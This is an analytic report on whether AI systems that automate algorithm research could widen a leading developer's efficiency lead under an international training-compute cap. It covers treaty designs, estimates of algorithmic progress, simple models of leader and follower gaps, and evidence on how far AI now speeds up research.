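# Would AI-automated research widen the lead of top AI developers under a training-compute cap?

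## What does a training-compute cap limit, and what does it leave free?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that may go into training one AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed an international cap to slow or stop the development of systems they consider dangerous. They chose to limit computation because a developer needs thousands of costly, specialised chips to train a leading model, and inspectors can find and count chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

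Two developers can train very different models with the same amount of computation if one knows better methods. A cap limits computation but leaves the methods to each developer. If AI systems do more of the work of finding better methods, the developer with the best systems may find them fastest, and its lead could grow even if every developer obeys the cap.

### Training, and the unit for measuring it

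A large language model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Post-training is later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

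Each of these shifts takes additions and multiplications, and each such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOPS, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because regulatory proposals use both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about ten thousand times as much. The largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

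Developers also use their chips outside the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute goes into training small models to test whether a new network design or data mix helps. Inference compute goes into running trained models, whether to answer customers or to write code for the developer's own staff. An AI system that does research needs inference to think up ideas and write programs, and experiments to find out whether the ideas work. Much the same chips can do all of this, so developers can use the hours that a cap takes away from large training runs for experiments and inference.

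### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If it doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a cap allows 10²⁴ FLOP per training run and two developers both use all of it, but the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's. Measured against the follower's methods, the leader has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the follower would need three times the cap to train an equally good model. The follower could close this gap by renting three times as many chips if there were no cap, but under the cap it can do so only by using better methods.

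The cap also changes where progress comes from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the raw computation used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and that pre-training efficiency grows by a factor of about three a year. Together, these make effective compute grow more than tenfold a year. Once every developer has reached a fixed cap, raw computation stops growing, and any further growth in effective compute has to come from efficiency.

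### How fast efficiency grows

Much of the later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Scher and colleagues take from it that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, and that the transformer alone (the network design behind today's language models) cut them 7.2-fold. The study covers pre-training in the decade up to 2023, so its yearly rate is best read as a description of past progress.

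Whitfill and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), reach a similar number, 3.5 times a year, by a different route. They begin with the "time horizon" that the testing organisation METR measures: the length of task, in the working time of skilled people, that a model completes half of the time. Treating the horizon as a function of effective compute, they solve for the growth of efficiency:

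$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\varepsilon} - g_C$$

Here g_Y, g_C and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one per cent. Any growth in the horizon that compute cannot account for is attributed to algorithms. This includes gains from post-training, since METR tests finished models. The weakest part of the estimate is ε, which Whitfill and colleagues derived from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and they advise caution in applying it to others. The result depends heavily on ε. If it were half as large, the same data would imply that algorithmic efficiency grows more than 12-fold a year.

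Ho now guesses that progress is faster. In a 2026 piece for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, he puts it at around 10 times a year across all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Much of the gap between 3 and 10 comes from counting post-training as well as pre-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by the developer Anthropic that post-training adds a further threefold gain each year, which would make the combined gain about ninefold.

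The rest comes from thin data and strong assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly checked this by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. It found yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median near tenfold, and called the method quite unreliable. Ho also concedes that one of his own papers assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. He calls that assumption clearly false and reports Whitfill's argument that it could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. The assumption is especially problematic here because it rules out any software gap between leading developers and their followers.

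The advantage of a better design can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs in runs of different sizes. Ho cites its finding that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be developers scaling up one good design. By Ho's account, these results imply that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, but that figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and he doubts it.

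The gap between these estimates makes a large difference to a cap. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods a little over four years from now. If it grows tenfold a year, that would happen in two years. Both calculations assume that efficiency keeps growing at the same pace under the cap, which is doubtful for any gains that came from ever larger runs.

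### What a rule could count

A limit on computing power can apply to each training run, to everything a developer computes over a period, or to the chips it owns.

| The rule limits | Experiments | Inference | Algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Limits their size, leaves their number open | Free | Free, unless a separate rule bans it |
| FLOP per developer per year | Limits their total, in competition with training | Limited only if the quota counts it | Ideas free, tests rationed |
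| Chips owned or produced | Limits their total | Limited, unless inference-only chips are exempt | Ideas free, tests rationed |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed example of a cap on individual training runs. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to human survival. They published the draft in November 2025 and intend the United States and China to lead the coalition. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review, wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. Training below 10²² FLOP is unrestricted.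 An international technical body can adjust the thresholds and grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, and about a hundred times below today's largest runs. Scher and colleagues set it this low as a buffer against algorithmic progress. They also count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft lets owners keep running such models. When the cap begins, a leader may therefore still have a model well beyond any that developers are allowed to train.

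The draft covers experiments only in part. Article II defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so a trial that trains a small model is itself a training run and must stay below the limit. It is less clear whether the draft limits how many trials a developer runs. The definition includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", long series of trials that compare settings, but does not specify when separate trials count as one search.

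Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at half their top speed in a low-precision format, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which is among the largest, would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A developer that did one such run a year would have more than 99.9 per cent of its computing time left. Other provisions in the MIRI draft would restrict how developers could use that time, above all a ban on research into better algorithms, but a cap on each run alone would not.

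Even this strict text leaves inference largely open. Article VII calls for inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to check that chips are not used for banned training, while services built on existing models continue. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such research. If a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the model could help find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

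Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done to show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden training run. They also favour slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups could no longer train a large model together but each could still run one efficiently. Such a regime would stop a giant training run but still allow a large workforce of automated researchers.

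A cap on total operations over a period would limit more than a cap on each training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "compute usage quotas" among the rules that governments could write, but the idea is much less developed than the cap per run. Under a yearly budget that counts everything, each experiment and each hour of an automated researcher's work would leave the developer less compute for training. If the budget left out inference, the leader could still run its AI researchers without limit, but they would have to be selective about what they tested because experiments would still count. Registers like those Scher and Thiergart propose would supply most of the information that such a quota needs.

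Hardware limits take several forms. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals cite 10²⁰ FLOPS, or roughly 100,000 H100s, as a limit on the capacity of one cluster. The MIRI draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared, monitored site. It also permits limits on yearly chip production. Its hardware rules thus mainly help enforce the cap on each training run.

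Mint's October 2026 opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, whose writers had worked on a longer report on the same plan, describes a more radical version called a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips for running approved ones, some with the model's weights built into the circuits. Older chips would gradually leave service. This is close to the reverse of a yearly quota that excludes inference, because AI researchers could run in growing numbers while the compute for testing their ideas shrank. The article says the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves.

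### Whether any cap exists

No international cap on training compute was in force as of 20 November 2026, and the talks between the United States and China concerned other matters. The FLOP thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent, impose duties on developers but do not forbid training runs above the thresholds. American export controls on chips restrict hardware, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them to cover computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. But these are controls that one country imposes on another, and they do not limit what American developers may train.

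Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow its pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, Washington and Beijing agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). That channel was still not operational in mid-November (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord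 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for human control of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the AI agreement Bessent presented afterwards concerns human involvement in military decisions.

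Other initiatives also stop short of a cap. In September, leaders of twenty countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and a possible United Nations body that would act when systems cross capability thresholds, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House that month has no legal force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

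### The claim under examination

Suppose governments adopted a cap per training run and everyone obeyed it. Leader and follower would then use the same FLOP to train a model, and any difference in effective compute would come from algorithmic efficiency. Because the cap doesn't limit inference, the leader could run many copies of its best permitted model as researchers and test their ideas in experiments below the cap. Better algorithms would give it a more capable model at the same cap, and so better researchers for the next round. The argument for a widening lead is that this would raise the leader's efficiency faster than followers could raise theirs through their own research and by learning from the leader. A threefold gap, for example, would then widen every year. The argument fails if AI researchers add little to the pace of discovery when experiments are capped, or if followers copy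 quickly enough to keep up.

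## When would automated research turn a fixed gap into a growing one?

A model with two developers and a few constants is enough to work out when the gap between leader and follower would keep growing. Most of the constants below are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so the results are not a forecast.

"Gap" can mean three things here. The efficiency gap is the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The capability gap is the difference in what their best models can do, as measured by some test. One of these can grow while another shrinks.

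### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple law of motion for a follower. Its speed is the sum of its own research and a fixed share of its distance from the leader:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, both on an index from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The constant δ is the copying rate. The follower learns more from copying when it is further behind, and copying stops once it catches up, so it cannot take the lead by copying alone.

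Gan infers δ from estimates that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only about six months. Gan's follower takes twice as long because much of its speed came from copying, which fades as the gap closes. Gan calculates that the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and that copying supplies 81 per cent of its progress at the start. That share is sensitive to the assumed lead. In a simpler version with constant speeds, it is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

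None of this has been measured. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and the sole author of this November 2026 working paper, calls the calibration illustrative. The figures of six and 12 months are judgments from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's paper also deals with a different policy, a pause in which two countries stop improving their models while their chip stocks keep growing. It does not apply the law to algorithmic efficiency under a cap on each training run. The law can be used that way by letting F stand for the logarithm of efficiency and assuming that followers copy methods in the same way as they copy capability in general.

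### Constant speeds

Let G be the efficiency gap in powers of ten, so that G = 1 means that the leader is ten times as efficient and G = 2 a hundred times. The leader's efficiency rises by v powers of ten a year, and the follower's own research adds a powers of ten a year. The borrowed law then becomes

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - a - \delta G$$

When the gap is small, the follower copies little and the leader pulls away. As the gap widens, the follower copies faster, until copying makes up the whole difference between v and a. The gap then settles at (v − a)/δ. Gan derives the same final gap for a leader that advances at a steady pace.

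The three cases below use δ = 1 a year, a little slower than Gan's rate, which comes to about 1.3. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so at this rate a follower that did no research of its own would close only 63 per cent of the gap in a year if the leader made no progress.

| Leader's speed (v) | Follower's own speed (a) | Efficiency gap settles at | Calendar lag settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 3× | 6 months |
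| 2 | 0.5 | about 32× | 9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 10× | 6 months |

At v = 1, the leader's efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess for recent progress across all training. The follower's would rise about threefold a year without copying. Once the follower is half a power of ten behind, copying adds another half a power of ten a year, and it improves as fast as the leader. The leader takes six months to improve by half a power of ten, so the follower stays six months behind.

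Suppose AI researchers then double the leader's speed and do nothing for the follower. The efficiency gap grows from about 3 to about 32, and the lag grows from six months to nine. If AI researchers double both speeds, the efficiency gap still grows, from about 3 to 10, but the lag stays at six months.

The lag equals (1 − a/v)/δ, so it depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, a/v, and the copying rate, δ. When everyone's research accelerates in proportion, the lag stays the same, but each month of it contains more progress, so the efficiency gap grows. Someone who tracked only that gap would conclude that the leader was pulling away, even though followers still reached each level after the same delay.

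The gap takes time to settle. If the leader's speed jumps from 1 to 2 while the follower's stays at 0.5, the gap grows from about 3 to 14 after one year, 23 after two and 28 after three, and eventually levels off at 32. For the first year or two, it would be hard to distinguish from a gap that grows without limit.

Slower copying makes this phase last longer. With δ = 0.2, v = 1 and a = 0.5, a gap of 3 grows to 25 within three years and eventually levels off at about 316, when the lag is two and a half years. Few policies last long enough for such a gap to level off, so in practice it keeps growing.

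In the model, as long as the leader never slows down, the lag also cannot settle above 1/δ (one year when δ = 1), however fast the leader accelerates. This is because a follower that copies at rate δ is always at least as efficient as a weighted average of the leader's past efficiency levels, whose average age is 1/δ.

That ceiling generously assumes that a follower's copying speeds up in step with the gap, however large the gap gets. A real follower has to understand each method, adapt it to its own software and test it, all with limited staff and chips. If the follower can absorb at most one power of ten a year, then with v = 2 and a = 0.5 the gap grows by half a power of ten every year without end, and the lag grows by three months a year. This growth doesn't require any feedback from AI to research.

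### When better models speed up research

So far the speeds have been fixed, but in the argument for a widening lead, better models speed up research. In Gan's full model, research at the top of the capability index is ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute.

A simpler version shows what the feedback does to the gap. It extends Gan's law and does not come from the paper. Start leader and follower at the same efficiency, with research speeds v and a. The two may differ because one has more chips or better staff. In Gan's calibration the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at equal capability. Now let each developer's speed rise by k for every further tenfold gain in its own efficiency, where k is the feedback strength. If the leader has gained E_L powers of ten and the follower E_F, then

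$$\frac{dE_L}{dt} = v + kE_L, \qquad \frac{dE_F}{dt} = a + kE_F + \delta G$$

The gap G is E_L − E_F, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (v - a) + (k - \delta)\,G$$

Feedback widens the gap and copying narrows it, both in proportion to its size. If k is smaller than δ, the gap settles at (v − a)/(δ − k), which is wider than it would be without feedback. If k equals δ, the gap grows by v − a powers of ten every year. If k is larger than δ, the gap grows faster as it widens.

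The next table follows two developers that start level, with v = 1, a = 0.5 and δ = 1.

| Feedback strength (k) | Leader's own gain in two years | Efficiency gap after two years | Calendar lag after two years | Efficiency gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 2.7× | 5 months | settles at about 3× |
| 0.5 | 2,700× | 4.3× | 3 months | settles at 10× |
| 1 | 2.4 million× | 10× | under 2 months | grows about threefold a year |
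| 1.5 | 5 trillion× | 52× | about 1 month | grows ever faster |

The second column shows how quickly research must accelerate for the gap to compound. With constant k, the leader's research speed grows exponentially at the rate k. At k = 1 it grows by a factor of 2.7 every year, and within two years the leader needs less than a millionth of the original compute for the same result. Compute savings have a limit, and progress on that scale would surely reach it. So when followers copy as quickly as δ = 1, a gap can compound only during an explosion in research too rapid to last long.

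If copying is slow, the leader's speed needs to grow much less for the gap to compound. At δ = 0.2, the threshold is about 22 per cent a year. Whether the gap compounds therefore depends at least as much on how well the leader keeps its methods secret as on how good its AI researchers are.

The calendar lag is shorter in the rows with stronger feedback, even where the efficiency gap compounds. By the second year of the last row, the follower reaches each level about a month after the leader, but the leader makes enormous progress in that month. Whether this counts as a widening lead depends on what a developer or government could do with a one-month lead.

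The cases are also hard to tell apart early on because estimates of efficiency are so uncertain. After one year, the efficiency gaps in the four rows are 2.1, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.5.

### Delay and difficulty

The linear test assumes that k stays constant and that a new method helps at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions in a model of several developers. It rests on a "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics:

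$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, a stands for how much a better model raises the productivity of later research, and no longer for the follower's speed. The factor χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. The denominator σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and when it is below 1, the effect shrinks over successive rounds.

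Near any given point, k corresponds in Burtsev's model to the current speed of progress multiplied by (χa − σ). So k is positive exactly when R exceeds 1, which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. For the gap to compound, k must also exceed δ, so a leader could enter self-sustaining acceleration and still fail to pull away from its followers. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough even for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

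Rising difficulty helps followers. In Burtsev's basic version, progress gets harder without limit as a developer nears the end of what a research paradigm can offer, so R eventually falls below 1 and k turns negative. The leader reaches that point first and slows down while followers still face easier problems. A new paradigm can restart the process. Gan instead assumes that each step up in capability multiplies research speed by the same factor. In that case k grows with research speed and, without rising difficulty, would eventually exceed any fixed δ. Which assumption is closer to the truth matters more than the current value of k.

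Burtsev shows that the delay between an improvement and the faster research it enables does not move the threshold at R = 1, but does limit how quickly a difference can build up. However much a developer spends, a difference can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. With R = 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. Quick development cycles therefore give a leader an advantage that does not depend on the quality of its ideas.

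Burtsev also simulates three closed laboratories that learn little from each other. The leader starts at exactly R = 1 and the other two start below 1, and the gaps between their capabilities grow gradually over successive cycles. The widening-lead argument predicts this pattern, but Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and took none of them from data.

In this model, unlike in Gan's, the leader can gain from being copied. What one developer learns from another makes its later research more productive, and some of the resulting discoveries flow back. In a second simulation, three developers that could not sustain acceleration separately do so by exchanging results freely. They take 2.8 years to get from the model's threshold for general AI to its threshold for superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. If Burtsev's version is closer to reality,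 faster copying would narrow the gap but speed up the whole field, which would work against a cap meant to slow it down.

### A leader that keeps outspending

The gap can also grow without feedback. If k = 0 but the leader's research budget rises every year while the follower's does not, the resting point (v − a)/δ keeps increasing.

With δ = 1 again, the settled case with v = 1 and a = 0.5 has an efficiency gap of about 3. If the leader's speed then rises by 0.5 each year, the gap reaches about 33 after three years and grows about tenfold every two years from then on. The lag lengthens from six months to about eight over those three years, then slowly approaches its ceiling of a year.

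A cap on each training run could allow this. Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, the leader in this example needs a little over six times as much research compute after three years as at the start. That is a large increase, but a developer might manage it by moving chips to research that it could no longer use for giant training runs.

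To hold the efficiency gap steady, the follower has to raise its speed each year by the same amount as the leader. Matching the leader's percentage increase is not enough, as the first table showed when both speeds doubled. The gap keeps growing by this route only while the leader's spending grows, and it settles at a higher level once that spending levels off.

The test of k against δ assumes that both developers have the same k, but a leader with the budget to run more copies of its model as researchers may get more speed out of each tenfold gain in efficiency. The equation for the gap then has an extra term, the difference between the two values of k multiplied by the leader's total gain so far. That term grows with each of the leader's discoveries, so the gap can grow without limit even when both values of k are below δ. Burtsev's model has a related effect. More compute does not change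 whether R exceeds 1, but once R exceeds 1, more compute speeds up progress and raises k.

So the test comparing k with δ is most reliable for two developers with similar resources. A leader with many times the follower's chips can widen its lead without passing the test.

### Does a wider efficiency gap mean a wider gap in what models can do?

Even a hundredfold efficiency gap might not make the leader's model much better, because each doubling of effective compute may improve a model less than the last.

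Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build an argument for convergence on this. The three MIT researchers compare a developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 every time. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. They measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next fragment of text, which follows a scaling law:

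$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

C is effective compute, L₀ is the error that no model can remove, and the values A = 1070 and α = 0.155 come from earlier work. Because the exponent is small, a tenfold increase in effective compute removes only about 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. The richer developer's advantage in loss grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although its advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

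The same formula applies under a cap if the difference in effective compute comes from algorithms instead of money. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the leader is ten times as efficient as the follower. With the values of A and α above, the follower's avoidable loss is 0.20 and the leader's is 0.14, a difference of 0.06. If the follower later becomes a thousand times as efficient as it was, and the leader's advantage widens to a hundredfold, their avoidable losses fall to 0.07 and 0.03. The gap in loss has then shrunk by two fifths, to under 0.04, even though the efficiency gap has grown tenfold.

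Gundlach and colleagues assume that the scaling law continues to hold, that both developers train on the same fixed distribution of human text, and that better algorithms reach everyone at the same rate. A leader with secret methods would violate the last assumption, but it can be relaxed a good deal. However large the efficiency gap, the leader's advantage in loss cannot exceed the follower's avoidable loss, so that advantage must eventually shrink if the follower's efficiency keeps rising.

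The assumption about human text is the weaker one. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach models skills that are not in human writing, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in that case, or in contests between opponents, where a small edge can decide who wins. Their data are also mixed. On a public leaderboard, cheap models have been catching up with the best ones, but in their comparison of models by size, the gap looks constant or growing.

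In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that the conclusion depends on the metric. If the metric has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the developers' scores converge in the long run because both models end up near the top. If it has no limit, the scores converge only if they rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. METR's time horizon has no upper limit and rises as a power of compute, so the better-resourced developer stays ahead on that metric.

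Suppose that, under a cap, a hundredfold gain in effective compute lengthened the time horizon tenfold, and the efficiency gap stayed tenfold. The leader's models would always handle tasks about three times as long as the follower's, for example three hours versus one at first and three months versus one later. But on a test of one-hour tasks, both developers' models would approach a perfect score, and the difference between their scores would vanish. Fogelson and colleagues make this point with chess, where engines may keep improving for a very long time but any cheap smartphone already beats the world champion.

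Fogelson and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming shared algorithmic progress is a simplification, since a leading company may keep its innovations to itself. They argue that their long-run results hold as long as some progress is shared across the field. But even on measures that converge, the gap widens first, and they expect that leading models could stay well ahead for a substantial period.

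Which measure matters therefore depends on the danger. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through the synthesis of a dangerous substance, the important measure is the calendar lag, the time followers take to acquire that ability. In a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, the better model may keep an advantage even if both models would score 99 per cent on any fixed test.

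The choice of measure also affects the feedback. If k is constant, every tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same amount to research speed. But if most research consists of tasks with a fixed standard, such as writing correct code for an experiment, better models add little once they do these tasks reliably, and k falls as both developers approach that point. If research speed instead depends on how long a project an AI system can complete without help, a leader whose systems can handle longer projects keeps its research advantage, and k may keep its value for much longer.

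## How much do AI systems speed up efficiency research now?

The argument for a widening lead assumes that AI systems help the leader find better algorithms faster. Researchers write code, run experiments, and occasionally find a change that reduces the compute needed for training. Only these changes raise algorithmic efficiency, and only if the results can be repeated and hold in larger models. AI systems now write most of the code at one leading laboratory and run well-specified experiments faster than people do. There is much less evidence that they speed up the discovery of lasting improvements.

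### Writing code

The most detailed public figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

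Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but nobody was going to do that, so the fixes did not bring any research result four years closer.

Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and such estimates should be adjusted downwards. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people still find it hard to judge their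 own speed. METR raised this problem again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before it automates all of it.

According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual Anthropic researcher's productivity.

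Coding agents speed up a company's research less than they speed up its programming. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and agents write it eight times as fast, the whole project runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant code would make it only 1.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

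Much of the code also needs that review. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but is now about as good.

### Running experiments towards a set goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing certain checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

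The test shows that each new model is much better than the last at a task whose score is easy to compute, but it does not show that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the gain depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already worked hard to remove waste from the programs that train leading models.

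Anthropic's agents have also done well on a less mechanical problem. It was an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from what the weak supervisor achieves alone to what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and a similar failure in efficiency research would rule out a gain.

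Choosing the next experiment is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, chose a poor next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent.

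An older comparison of AI agents and people shows why the length of a project matters. METR's RE-Bench gives both the same machine-learning research tasks. According to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the best agents using 2024 models scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. People were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time.

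### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public test of whether agents can find new improvements uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, as quickly as possible. Entrants all use eight H100 chips and must reach the same loss (prediction error) on text the model has not seen. They may change almost anything else, from the design of the network to how the program moves data between chips.

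Between May 2024 and April 2026, the entrants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. People did nearly all of this work. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and inventions a factor of 1.6. One invention, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters, later went into large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. So the contest sometimes produces methods that matter for leading models, even though its own model is tiny.

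Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human contributor. METR judged all four to be real but fairly shallow improvements. Two of them speed up calculations on the chips by about one per cent each. Another system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents produce shallower ideas than people, since many recent human records are similarly shallow. It is also not known how many attempts failed or how much help the systems had.

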